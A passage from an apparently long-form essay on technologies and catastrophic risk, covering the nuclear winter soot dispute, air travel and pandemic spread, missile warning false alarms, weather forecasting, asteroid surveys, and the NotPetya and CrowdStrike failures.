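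The fiercest dispute is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated fires after an India–Pakistan war with 100 weapons. They concluded that only about 0.2 million tonnes of soot would rise high enough to last, compared with 5 million in the work that Xia's team built on. Xia's co-author Alan Robock and others objected that the Los Alamos team had modelled an American suburb with far less fuel than a dense South Asian city, and had simulated the fire for less than an hour. A 2020 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory supported parts of both positions. In its simulations, soot from lightly built areas stayed low and soon washed out, while soot from dense areas rose and cooled the climate for several years.

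Both American laboratories design nuclear weapons and Robock campaigns against them, so none of these researchers is disinterested. Real fires don't settle the question either. Hiroshima had a firestorm but Nagasaki did not. Smoke from the burning Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991 stayed too low to affect the world's climate, though some had predicted it would. But smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 reached the stratosphere, where sunlight lifted it higher, as the theory predicts.

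A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the evidence for Congress in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The review runs from the choice of targets through fires and smoke to the effects on climate, farming and society. The committee found serious gaps in knowledge at every stage, recommended better data and comparisons between models, and did not endorse a single death toll. Its findings support neither dismissing nuclear winter nor treating 5 billion deaths as established.

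The largest war in Xia's study would be a global catastrophe even if none of the soot stayed in the atmosphere, because the direct deaths alone would exceed 4 per cent of humanity. The dispute over soot is about whether the toll would be hundreds of millions or billions.

### Was it a good trade?

The benefit and the danger of nuclear weapons can be compared in expected deaths, though all the figures here are illustrative. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that nuclear weapons prevented a world war that would have killed 70 million people. The expected benefit is then 35 million lives saved. A 0.7 per cent chance of a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people would cancel that benefit, because it also amounts to 35 million expected deaths.

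Spread over 81 years, 0.7 per cent is less than 0.01 per cent a year, which is lower than every estimate in the table of probabilities. The next table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. Each percentage is the chance of nuclear war over the whole period that would make the expected losses equal the expected benefit.

| Chance that the weapons prevented a war killing 70 million | If a nuclear war kills 360 million | If it kills 2 billion | If it kills 5 billion |
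|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9% | 0.35% | 0.14% |
| 50% | 9.7% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 17.5% | 3.2% | 1.3% |

Nuclear weapons look like a bad trade if nuclear winter is real and severe, even to someone who is nearly certain that deterrence works, but they could look like a good one if soot is a minor problem. If a nuclear war would kill 360 million people and there is a 50 per cent chance that the weapons prevented a war, the trade breaks even at an annual risk of nuclear war of about 0.13 per cent, which is within the range of the estimates. The conclusion therefore depends as much on how smoke rises from a burning city as on whether Waltz or Mueller is right about deterrence.

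The sum leaves out some benefits of nuclear weapons. They might have prevented more than one world war, and a conventional war fought with the bombers and missiles of the 1980s could have killed many more than 70 million people. Like any sum of expected deaths, it also doesn't account for whether civilization would recover. Extinction seems unlikely even after 5 billion deaths. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over a century, the same as his figure for climate change.

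Nuclear weapons probably made great-power war less frequent but probably also raised expected deaths. The second judgement is less certain, because it depends on at least a moderate chance that nuclear war would cause a severe nuclear winter. The lack of a nuclear war so far doesn't show that the reduction in great-power war was worth the added risk.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear physics also produced a source of electricity that releases almost no smoke. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009, mainly by replacing coal. They estimated that it had also prevented about 64 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions, a little more than the world now emits in a year. The number of deaths prevented could be several times higher or lower, depending on how harmful fine particles are and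 what countries would have built instead of reactors.

The worst accident, at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months. A group of United Nations agencies expected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed people, while some estimates for the whole of Europe reach 60,000. In 2011, a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. The government attributed one death to radiation, but the stress and disruption of evacuation contributed to more than 2,000. Even with the highest of these figures, the central estimate of lives saved by nuclear power is about 30 times the number lost.

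Nearly all of that benefit is fewer ordinary deaths. Nuclear power reduces catastrophic risk a little by slowing climate change, but it can also help countries build weapons. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Enrichment plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. If civilian programmes have raised the chance of nuclear war even slightly, that could outweigh all the lives saved by cleaner air. An extra 0.04 per cent chance of a war that kills 5 billion people would mean 2 million deaths on average.

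## Air travel and communication networks

Until the nineteenth century, germs and most news travelled no faster than a horse or a sailing ship. From the 1840s the electric telegraph carried messages far ahead of any traveller, and by the 1960s jets could take passengers between most large cities within a day. Fast travel spreads disease before people can prepare, although fast communication gives them earlier warning. Aircraft also let armies bomb cities far behind the front. Solar storms can disrupt the wires that carry messages and power.

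### Effective distance

The Black Death spread across fourteenth-century Europe as a wave, moving a few miles a day, so a town could judge its danger by its distance from the nearest outbreak. With air travel, distance is no longer a reliable guide to when a disease will arrive. A new disease in Hong Kong may reach Frankfurt before it reaches villages a few hundred miles inland.

*The Hidden Geometry of Complex, Network-Driven Contagion Phenomena* (Brockmann and Helbing, 2013) measures the distance between airports by passenger traffic instead of miles. Its data cover 25,453 direct connections between 4,069 airports, with about 8.9 million passengers a day. If P is the share of passengers leaving one airport who fly to another, the effective distance from the first to the second is 1 − log P. With natural logarithms, the distance is 1.7 if half the passengers take that flight and 7.9 if one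 in a thousand does.

The length of a route is the sum of the distances of its legs, and the effective distance between two places is the length of the shortest route. The formula uses a logarithm because the probabilities of taking each leg multiply, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Suppose 1 in 100 passengers leaving A fly directly to C, while half fly to a hub, and half of the passengers leaving the hub fly to C. The direct route has a length of 5.6 and the route through the hub only 3.4, so a disease spreading from A will probably reach C through the hub.

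In a simulated pandemic that began in Hong Kong, effective distance accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in arrival times, compared with 34 per cent for distance in miles. The good fit was partly expected, because the simulation used the same flight data as the formula for effective distance. The 2009 influenza pandemic was a better test. Distance from Mexico in miles accounted for only 4 per cent of the variation in when 140 countries confirmed their first case. Brockmann and Helbing plot a correlation of roughly 0.9 between effective distance and arrival time, which means effective distance accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation.

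For SARS, a coronavirus that reached 29 countries in 2003, the correlation was only about 0.5, which explains about a quarter of the variation. SARS infected fewer than 10,000 people, so a few people's movements could greatly change when it reached a country.

The method is most useful early in an outbreak, when nobody knows how contagious the disease is. Arrival time equals effective distance divided by the speed of the epidemic, and *Saving Human Lives* (2014) points out that effective distance depends only on the travel network. Health officials can therefore predict that a city at twice the effective distance will have about twice as long to prepare, even before they can say how many days that is.

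### Influenza by ship, COVID-19 by air

The 1918 influenza appeared in army camps in Kansas in March and at the French port of Brest in early April. By June it had spread across North America and continental Europe and reached Britain, China and India, according to *Public Health in a Federation*. Troopships carried it between continents, and *How effective were Australian Quarantine Stations in mitigating transmission aboard ships* suggests that railways helped spread it inland from the ports.

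COVID-19 probably began spreading in the second half of November 2019, and 72 countries outside mainland China had confirmed cases by 3 March 2020. Like the 1918 influenza, it therefore took about three months to reach several continents. The comparison is rough, because doctors in 1918 had no test for the virus and wartime shipping was unusually heavy. But it suggests that air travel sped up the spread between busy places less than one might expect.

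The difference is much bigger for remote places. The severe wave of the 1918 pandemic did not reach mainland Australia until around the start of 1919, while Australia confirmed its first COVID-19 case in January 2020, about two months after the outbreak began. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures* explains that long voyages gave outbreaks time to end on board. An air passenger who catches a virus on the way to the airport can land on another continent before feeling ill.

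### What travel restrictions achieved

In November 1918 the steamer *Talune* brought influenza from New Zealand to Western Samoa, where 19 to 22 per cent of the population died. American Samoa, just to the east, quarantined all arrivals for five days and recorded no influenza deaths. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker et al., 2008) compared 11 Pacific jurisdictions, including both Samoas.

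| Place | Quarantine | Influenza arrived | Deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict | 1920 | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict | August 1919 | 0.8 |
| Mainland Australia | Strict | January 1919 | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Strict | July 1921 | Under 10 |
| New Zealand | None | October 1918 | 7.4 |
| Fiji | Partial | 1918 | 52 |
| Tahiti | Partial | 1918 | 190 |
| Western Samoa | None | November 1918 | 190–220 |

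Partial quarantine, which released passengers who seemed well, failed. Even where quarantine was strict, the delay in influenza's arrival may not fully explain the low death rates. New Zealand had no systematic quarantine but a far lower death rate than Fiji, so poverty, medical care and earlier exposure to influenza must also have mattered. In Western Samoa, food shortages and a lack of medical help made the epidemic worse. Nobody knows why influenza was so mild when it finally reached American Samoa.

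*The effect of travel restrictions on the spread* (Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues, 2020) modelled the COVID-19 epidemic across more than 3,200 linked populations. In the model, China's closure of Wuhan to travel on 23 January 2020 delayed the epidemic in the rest of mainland China by only three to five days, because infected travellers had already reached other cities. The closure cut exported cases from China by 77 per cent at first, but exports from other Chinese cities began to make up the difference within two to three weeks.

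Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Impact of population movement on the spread of 2019-nCoV in China* that cases over the following week would have been 118 per cent higher without the Wuhan ban. With cases doubling about every 4.2 days, as in Chinazzi's model, that increase is equivalent to less than five days of growth.

The same arithmetic explains why even drastic limits on travel achieve little by themselves. If a country admits half as many travellers, the outbreak abroad has to double before the country receives as many infected people as it otherwise would have. Halving travel therefore delays the outbreak's arrival by one doubling time, or about four days. A 90 per cent cut delays it by the time the outbreak takes to grow tenfold, which is 14 days, and a 99 per cent cut delays it by 28 days.

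A delay is valuable if people use the time to act. In Chinazzi's model, when travel to and from China was cut by 90 per cent, other countries still detected 35 imported cases a day by 1 March. Also cutting transmission by 25 per cent, through measures such as isolating the sick, reduced the number to 5.

Clemens and Ginn (2020), in *Global Mobility and the Threat of Pandemics*, studied whether permanently lower travel would reduce the harm from pandemics. Across the influenza pandemics of 1889, 1918, 1957 and 2009, they found that the disease arrived one to two weeks later in countries with half as much travel beforehand, with no detectable reduction in deaths. This is good evidence against limiting ordinary travel as a defence against influenza, but it doesn't apply to a country that closes its borders almost completely when a pandemic begins.

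Near-total border closure can still delay an outbreak long enough to vaccinate most adults. According to *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories*, commercial flights had made timely quarantine unrealistic for most Pacific islands by 2009. But in 2020 Samoa and American Samoa stopped nearly all arrivals and quarantined the rest, and neither had a community outbreak of COVID-19 until early 2022, when most adults had been vaccinated. Few large countries could do the same for two years, because they have land borders or depend on too many daily arrivals.

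### The argument that travel makes pandemics less severe

Frequent travel might leave people better protected against deadly germs by also spreading mild ones. *Increased frequency of travel in the presence of cross-immunity* (Thompson, Thompson and colleagues, 2019) models this possibility with two linked populations. A mild strain spreads first, and infection with it gives partial protection, or cross-immunity, against a more virulent related strain that arrives later. With frequent travel, the mild strain reaches both populations, so a major epidemic of the virulent strain becomes less likely and may also be smaller.

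An example with invented numbers shows how large the benefit could be. In a simple model, if each infected person initially infects R others, the chance that a single case causes a major epidemic is 1 − 1/R. If R is 2 in a population that the mild strain never reached and that has no immunity, that chance is 50 per cent. If the mild strain has instead infected 80 per cent of people, and each of them is 60 per cent less likely to catch the virulent strain, R falls to about 1.04 and the chance of a major epidemic falls to about 4 per cent.

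Thompson and colleagues suggest that this effect may be one reason why there has been no pandemic as severe as that of 1918 in the century since. Their argument requires three things:

- A milder relative of the dangerous strain must arrive first and infect many people.
- Immunity to it must protect against the dangerous strain and last until that strain appears.
- Travel must not make dangerous strains much more likely to emerge.

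There is good evidence for cross-immunity. *Childhood immune imprinting to influenza A shapes birth year-specific risk* reports that every modern influenza pandemic has spared people born in certain years, presumably because of the strains they were exposed to as children. Similarly, *Immunological and virological questions for H5N1 pandemic emergence* reports that severe cases of H5N1 bird influenza were more common among people whose first influenza infection probably came from a more distantly related group of viruses.

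Evidence that isolation is dangerous comes mainly from islands and rural areas. Measles killed up to a quarter of the people on some Pacific islands when it first arrived, and *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century* notes that these epidemics ended once the most isolated islands joined the air network. Vaccines and better medical care arrived in the same period, however, so air travel can't fully explain the change. In 2019, after vaccination rates had collapsed, measles killed 83 people in Samoa even though the country had regular flights.

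During the 1918 pandemic, American soldiers from rural areas died at higher rates than those from cities, which fits the theory that city life had given people some protection. But among civilians, the death rate was higher in cities, as *Pathogenic Responses among Young Adults during the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* also reports. People in the countryside may have been less likely to catch the disease but more vulnerable if they did.

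A later paper, *The effect of the definition of 'pandemic' on quantitative assessments* (Singer, Thompson and Bonsall, 2021), gives a less hopeful result. Its model simulated ten regions and again let a milder strain spread first. The chance that the second strain caused epidemics in all ten regions generally rose with travel. High cross-immunity usually slowed this rise but did not reverse it.

The argument is therefore strongest for pathogens, such as influenza, that have mild relatives already in circulation. It is much less reassuring about a new virus like SARS-CoV-2 or a pathogen engineered to evade existing immunity. For the pathogens most likely to cause a global catastrophe, air travel probably raises the risk, mainly because it leaves less time to respond and fewer places that escape infection.

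### Bombing cities

The deadliest conventional air raid in history took place on the night of 9–10 March 1945, when 279 American B-29 bombers dropped about 1,665 tons of incendiary bombs on Tokyo. In earlier raids, crews had aimed at factories from high altitude and often missed because of cloud and strong winds. General Curtis LeMay instead sent them over a district of crowded wooden houses at 5,000 to 9,000 feet. The fires destroyed nearly 16 square miles, killed around 100,000 people and left a million homeless.

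Even at that rate, killing 80 million people would take 800 raids on equally flammable cities. Estimates of all deaths from bombing in the Second World War run from about 350,000 to 600,000 in Germany and from 240,000 to 900,000 in Japan, including the atomic bombs. The highest figures add up to 1.5 million, about 3 per cent of the war's total deaths by the lowest commonly cited estimate. Bombers made war much more dangerous for civilians, but conventional bombing was too slow and expensive to cause a global catastrophe by itself. Nuclear weapons removed that limit in August 1945, because one aircraft could then do as much damage as hundreds had before.

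### How flying became safer

Civil aviation has one of the best safety records of any technology. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying in a crash or attack fell 39-fold, from 1 in 350,000 per boarding between 1968 and 1977 to 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. A few bad crashes, such as the Air India disaster that killed 260 people in June 2025, can still change the figures for a short period.

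Engineers learned much about aircraft safety from accidents. After two Comet jets broke up in flight in 1954, British investigators put a Comet fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal cracked. The test showed that ordinary flights gradually weakened the cabin. Manufacturers in other countries used the published findings to design stronger aircraft.

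Sharing information about near misses was just as important. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident about six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. In 1976 the US government set up a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. NASA, not the aviation regulator, runs it, and pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes usually avoid a penalty.

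This method works because airlines make millions of similar flights and even the worst accident is small compared with a catastrophe. The deadliest, a collision between two jumbo jets in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. Flight recorders often preserve the evidence, investigators work under international rules to prevent future accidents rather than assign blame, and airlines have a strong commercial reason to reassure passengers. The system can still fail. A second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2019, months after flight-control software had contributed to the first crash.

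Nobody could learn to prevent nuclear war in this way, because the first full-scale war might leave no opportunity to apply the lessons. Crash statistics also exclude aviation's largest effect on catastrophic risk, which is the spread of disease. Barnett and Reig Torra estimated separately that infections aboard aircraft led to about 4,800 COVID-19 deaths between March 2020 and December 2022. That figure excludes deaths from the outbreaks that infected passengers started after they landed.

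### Disease reports

On 10 February 2003 a doctor asked subscribers to ProMED, an email network for reporting outbreaks, whether they knew about deaths from an unexplained illness in the Chinese city of Guangzhou. The next day China reported 305 cases and five deaths from what became known as SARS. Laboratories in several countries then shared results through a secure website and daily conference calls, and identified the virus within about a month. Health workers stopped the epidemic by July. They were also lucky that patients were most contagious after becoming visibly ill, which made isolation effective.

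Governments revised the International Health Regulations in 2005. The new rules let the World Health Organization act on information from non-governmental sources, but BlueSci (2024) reports that only about a third of countries can adequately detect and respond to public health emergencies.

In the COVID-19 pandemic, a warning spread online in time, but governments lacked either the information or the willingness to act on it. ProMED circulated a report of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 30 December 2019, but Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the disease spread between people until 20 January, three weeks later. In Chinazzi's model, Wuhan had about 118,000 infections by 22 January. At the model's growth rate, infections doubled five times in three weeks, so the city would have had only about 3,700 three weeks earlier. Acting then might have achieved far more than any later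 restriction on travel.

### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, one long letter from Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy in full. The Soviet ambassador sent his reports through a telegraph company whose messenger collected them by bicycle. Khrushchev announced his final decision over Moscow radio to save time.

The hotline that opened between Washington and Moscow in August 1963 used teleprinters rather than telephones, because written messages reduced the danger of mistranslation and gave leaders time to think. During the 1967 Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the two governments exchanged about 20 messages. In one, the Americans explained that aircraft from their fleet were going to help a damaged American ship, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake the flight for an attack.

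Nobody knows how many wars the hotline has prevented, but it costs very little and addresses a cause of accidental war. It works only if both sides are willing to talk. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Solar storms

The Sun sometimes throws out a huge cloud of magnetized gas. If one hits the Earth, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field, and the changing field drives electric currents through long conductors. Such disturbances must have happened many times before the nineteenth century without harming anyone, because people had not yet built long wires.

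The strongest geomagnetic storm on record struck in September 1859. It gave telegraph operators electric shocks, and some found they could send messages with their batteries disconnected. In March 1989 a weaker storm shut down Quebec's power grid in about 90 seconds and left six million people without electricity for around nine hours.

The main disagreement about a repeat of the 1859 solar storm is whether it would only shut down power grids or also destroy their largest transformers, which can take more than a year to replace. In 2012 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation concluded that a temporary grid collapse was more likely than widespread transformer damage. A year later, the insurance market Lloyd's estimated that 20 to 40 million Americans could lose power for between 16 days and two years, at a cost of $0.6 to $2.6 trillion. In 2025 Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge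 estimated that a severe storm would cause worldwide losses of $2.4 trillion over five years, less than half a per cent of world output over that time.

None of these studies gives a reliable death toll. A blackout of a few days would kill some vulnerable people, but one lasting a year across several continents could stop water supplies, food distribution and fertilizer production, and might qualify as a global catastrophe. Satellites can detect a solar eruption a day or so before it reaches Earth, but they can't measure its magnetic direction, which largely determines its severity, until less than an hour before it arrives. Operators still have time to reduce the load on vulnerable lines. Estimates of the chance of another storm like the one in 1859 range from under 2 per cent to about 12 per cent per decade.

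## Digital computing

A digital computer represents information as numbers and follows a program to process them. Computing has changed catastrophic risk mostly indirectly, through other technologies. For example, it sped up the development of nuclear weapons and improved weather forecasts.

### The hydrogen bomb

The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables. But its first large problem, in the winter of 1945–46, came from physicists at Los Alamos who wanted to know whether a hydrogen bomb was possible. They couldn't test a design on a small scale, so they had to calculate whether the reaction would keep going. By 1950, further calculations by hand and on ENIAC suggested that the original design would fail. The United States tested a different design in 1952, after more work on newer computers.

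Computers probably sped up the development of the hydrogen bomb but were not necessary for it. The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device in 1953, and its physicists had relied largely on teams of people with mechanical calculators.

### How missile warning works

A Soviet land-based missile could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine could arrive sooner. People couldn't compare reports from satellites and radars around the world that quickly, so both superpowers used computers to do it.

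In the American system, satellites detected the heat of a rocket's engine and radars tracked the missile. Computers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to the Pentagon, a backup command post and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. These three also received some of the satellite and radar data directly.

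Duty officers discussed suspicious signals in a conference call. If a threat seemed possible, a second call brought in senior commanders, and a third would have included the president. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted 147 first-stage calls about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980. Only four alarms reached the second stage, and none reached the third.

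### November 1979: a simulated attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Software that simulated such an attack had somehow fed its data into the live warning system. Crews at American missile silos received a preliminary warning, and at least ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that officers checked the original satellite and radar data within minutes, found no missiles and cancelled the alert.

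Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that account a distortion. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander wrote that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980). NORAD then moved its software testing to a separate $16 million centre, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

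The simulated attack was designed to look real, so officers could not have dismissed it just by looking at the screen. They needed data that had not passed through the same software.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

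At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC phoned NORAD, which had detected nothing, but the SAC duty officer still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine missiles and later 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed, according to Secretary of Defense Harold Brown's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter. The alarm lasted more than half an hour. Three days later, the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

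NORAD's own screens showed no attack because their data came by another route, and its staff couldn't see what NORAD was sending to everyone else. Afterwards, NORAD changed the test message and added a display of outgoing warnings. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's figures with the direct satellite and radar data before alerting the crews.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war, because people recognized the computer's mistake and took no irrevocable step. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) is less reassuring. It points out that officers kept following their checklists even though they could see from the direct data that there was no attack. Having a person in charge is little protection if the procedures don't allow for a broken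 machine. The blog adds that an AI-generated display could make the problem worse, since a call to NORAD might not help if nobody there knew how the system had produced the display.

The false warning may also have reached more senior officials than the senators' account suggests. A military aide once woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning the president when a third call told him it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but Forden writes that the November alarm began shortly before 9 a.m. The hour and the missile counts both fit the June alarm much better.

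Brown also worried that after repeated false alarms, someone might ignore a real one. In 1985, GAO found that NORAD's system was still reporting false events even after the repairs.

### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Relations were already very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

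The satellites looked for missiles rising above the edge of the Earth, against the blackness of space, to reduce false alarms from clouds and snow. But that night the Sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected unusually strong sunlight into the satellite's sensor. A program that should have filtered out the reflections failed, according to RFE/RL.

The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false. His superiors had told him many times that an American attack would be massive, and he didn't believe anyone would start a war with five missiles. Soviet ground radars also showed no attack, according to the AI Incident Database.

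Accounts differ on how much Petrov's decision mattered. Forden reports that Petrov refused to pass the alert to his superiors. But Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022) explains that the computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically, and that Petrov's contribution was to tell his superiors this one was false. At least three higher levels of command would then have assessed the alarm. Even if they had all believed it, Soviet plans called for waiting until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet territory before launching anything.

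If that account of Soviet plans is right, the policy of waiting protected the world more than Petrov did. He still deserves credit, because the system's designers were proud that computers rather than people assessed the signals, and it took courage to contradict them. But his reasoning depended on the error being small, and his decision would have been much harder if the satellites had reported 500 missiles.

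### Was computerized warning worth the risk?

Early warning makes a surprise attack less tempting, because the defender can get bombers off the ground or launch missiles before the attack arrives. It can also reassure leaders. In January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. Forden infers that Russia's satellites helped calm President Yeltsin by showing no launches from American missile fields.

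Two independent sources of data are much safer than one. Suppose satellites and radars each produce ten false alarms a year, at random times, and each alarm lasts ten minutes. Two alarms overlap if they start within ten minutes of each other, so the expected number of overlaps a year is 10 × 10 × 20 / 525,600 (the number of minutes in a year), or about one every 260 years. But this holds only if nothing can cause both alarms at once. The errors of 1979 and 1980 arose in the computers that handled data from all the sensors, where a single fault could make it look as if every system had detected a missile attack.

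The main drawback of early warning comes from using it to launch missiles before the enemy's arrive. *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (Podvig, 2003) points out that this policy requires keeping missiles ready to launch immediately. It also leaves leaders little time to decide, from about half an hour to almost none if the attack seems to come from a nearby submarine.

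*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) assumes that the United States and Russia normally require signs of an attack from both satellites and radars, but accept signs from either in a crisis to save time. If so, this safeguard is weakest when leaders are most likely to believe a false alarm. None of the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 happened during a confrontation as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis, so they are limited evidence about what would happen in one.

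Nobody has a reliable figure for the risk of accidental nuclear war. In a thesis prompted by NORAD's false alarms, Weir, Gafford and Marsh found that such a war was not very probable. In 2016 RAND reported that the United States did not seem to have a consistent method for assessing the risk.

The effect of attack warning on the risk of nuclear war probably depended on how governments used it. Using it to send bombers into the air probably reduced the risk, because bombers are safer there and can be recalled. Missiles can't be recalled, and launching them on warning adds much less to deterrence because submarines can retaliate after an attack without any warning. A policy of launching on warning therefore probably increased the risk of war by mistake more than it reduced the risk of a surprise attack.

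Only three of Russia's warning satellites seemed to be working by March 2025, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive*. During an earlier decline in the fleet, Podvig argued that losing satellites was unlikely to raise the risk of a mistaken launch, because Russian commanders had never relied on them. Forden's account of 1995 suggests a reason to worry anyway, since a government without satellites has less evidence that it is not under attack.

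### Weather forecasts

In 1950 meteorologists used ENIAC to make the first computer weather forecasts. Predicting the next 24 hours took about 24 hours of work. Modern forecasting uses the same basic method. Computers divide the atmosphere into millions of boxes and use measurements from satellites, aircraft and balloons to estimate the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each. They then use the laws of physics to calculate how these will change over the next few minutes, and repeat this until they reach the end of the forecast period.

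Smaller grid boxes in a weather model give more detail but need far more computing. Halving their width quadruples the number needed to cover the Earth and usually halves the time between steps, so the work grows eightfold. Small errors in the starting measurements also grow quickly. If they double every two days, halving the initial error extends a useful forecast by only two days. Forecasters therefore run dozens of forecasts from slightly different starting points to estimate how likely each outcome is.

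Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet estimated in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (2015) that forecasts had been gaining about one day of skill per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was about as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. The gains came from faster computers, better satellites and a better understanding of the atmosphere.

Machine learning may speed up that progress. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an operational model that learns from decades of past weather instead of solving the physical equations. The centre reported that the model was up to 20 per cent more accurate on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. The US weather agency, NOAA, introduced similar models in December 2025 and reported that one set of forecasts stayed useful for 18 to 24 hours longer than its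 conventional ones, a gain that would have taken nearly a decade at the old rate.

These models still depend on conventional systems for their starting conditions, and they may be less reliable in the most dangerous weather because the past data they learn from contains few examples of such extremes. Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues found in 2025 that a leading physics-based model predicted record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than several machine-learning models.

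No single storm is likely to kill 80 million people, so better forecasts mostly reduce deaths from ordinary disasters such as cyclones.

### Finding asteroids

An asteroid more than a kilometre wide could cause a global catastrophe by filling the upper atmosphere with dust and soot, which would ruin harvests. Since the 1990s, astronomers have searched for such asteroids with digital cameras and software that picks out moving points of light. Other programs calculate each asteroid's path over the next century. Astronomers have now found more than 95 per cent of the roughly 900 near-Earth asteroids of this size, and none has a significant chance of hitting the Earth in that time.

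In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an asteroid 1 to 10 kilometres wide hitting the Earth at about 1 in 6,000 in an average century, but only 1 in 120,000 in the next one. The second figure is 20 times lower because surveys had found 95 per cent of these asteroids, and almost all the remaining risk comes from the other 5 per cent. As with climate sensitivity, the estimate has changed but the danger itself has not. The surveys would reduce the danger if they found an asteroid on course for the Earth in time for someone to deflect it. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid about 160 metres wide and changed its orbit around a larger one, which showed that deflection might be possible.

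Astronomers have found fewer than half of the estimated 25,000 near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide, each large enough to devastate a region. Comets from the outer solar system are rarer, but astronomers would have much less warning of an impact.

Asteroid warnings can be wrong too, but there is usually time to check them, whereas the officers at SAC had minutes to make sense of their screens. In February 2025 the estimated chance that 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to 3.1 per cent. Astronomers had nearly eight years to check the estimate, and further observations reduced it to almost zero within days.

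### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

Computing has also made many organizations depend on the same software, so a single piece of software can now fail in thousands of them at once. The table compares two of the worst cases.

| | NotPetya, June 2017 | CrowdStrike, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Attack by Russian military hackers | Faulty update to security software |
| Spread | From Ukrainian tax software to more than 60 countries | About 8.5 million Windows computers, under 1% of the total |
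| Estimated cost | About $10 billion | $5.4 billion for the largest 500 US companies, excluding Microsoft |
| Recovery | Days to months | Mostly within ten days |

NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not get their data back. It spread between computers using stolen passwords and a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. It had lost every copy of the records that controlled access to its network except one in Ghana, which survived because a power cut had taken it offline.

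The CrowdStrike failure was an accident. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many affected machines crashed whenever they started up, so technicians had to repair them one by one. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations and some emergency phone lines stopped working.

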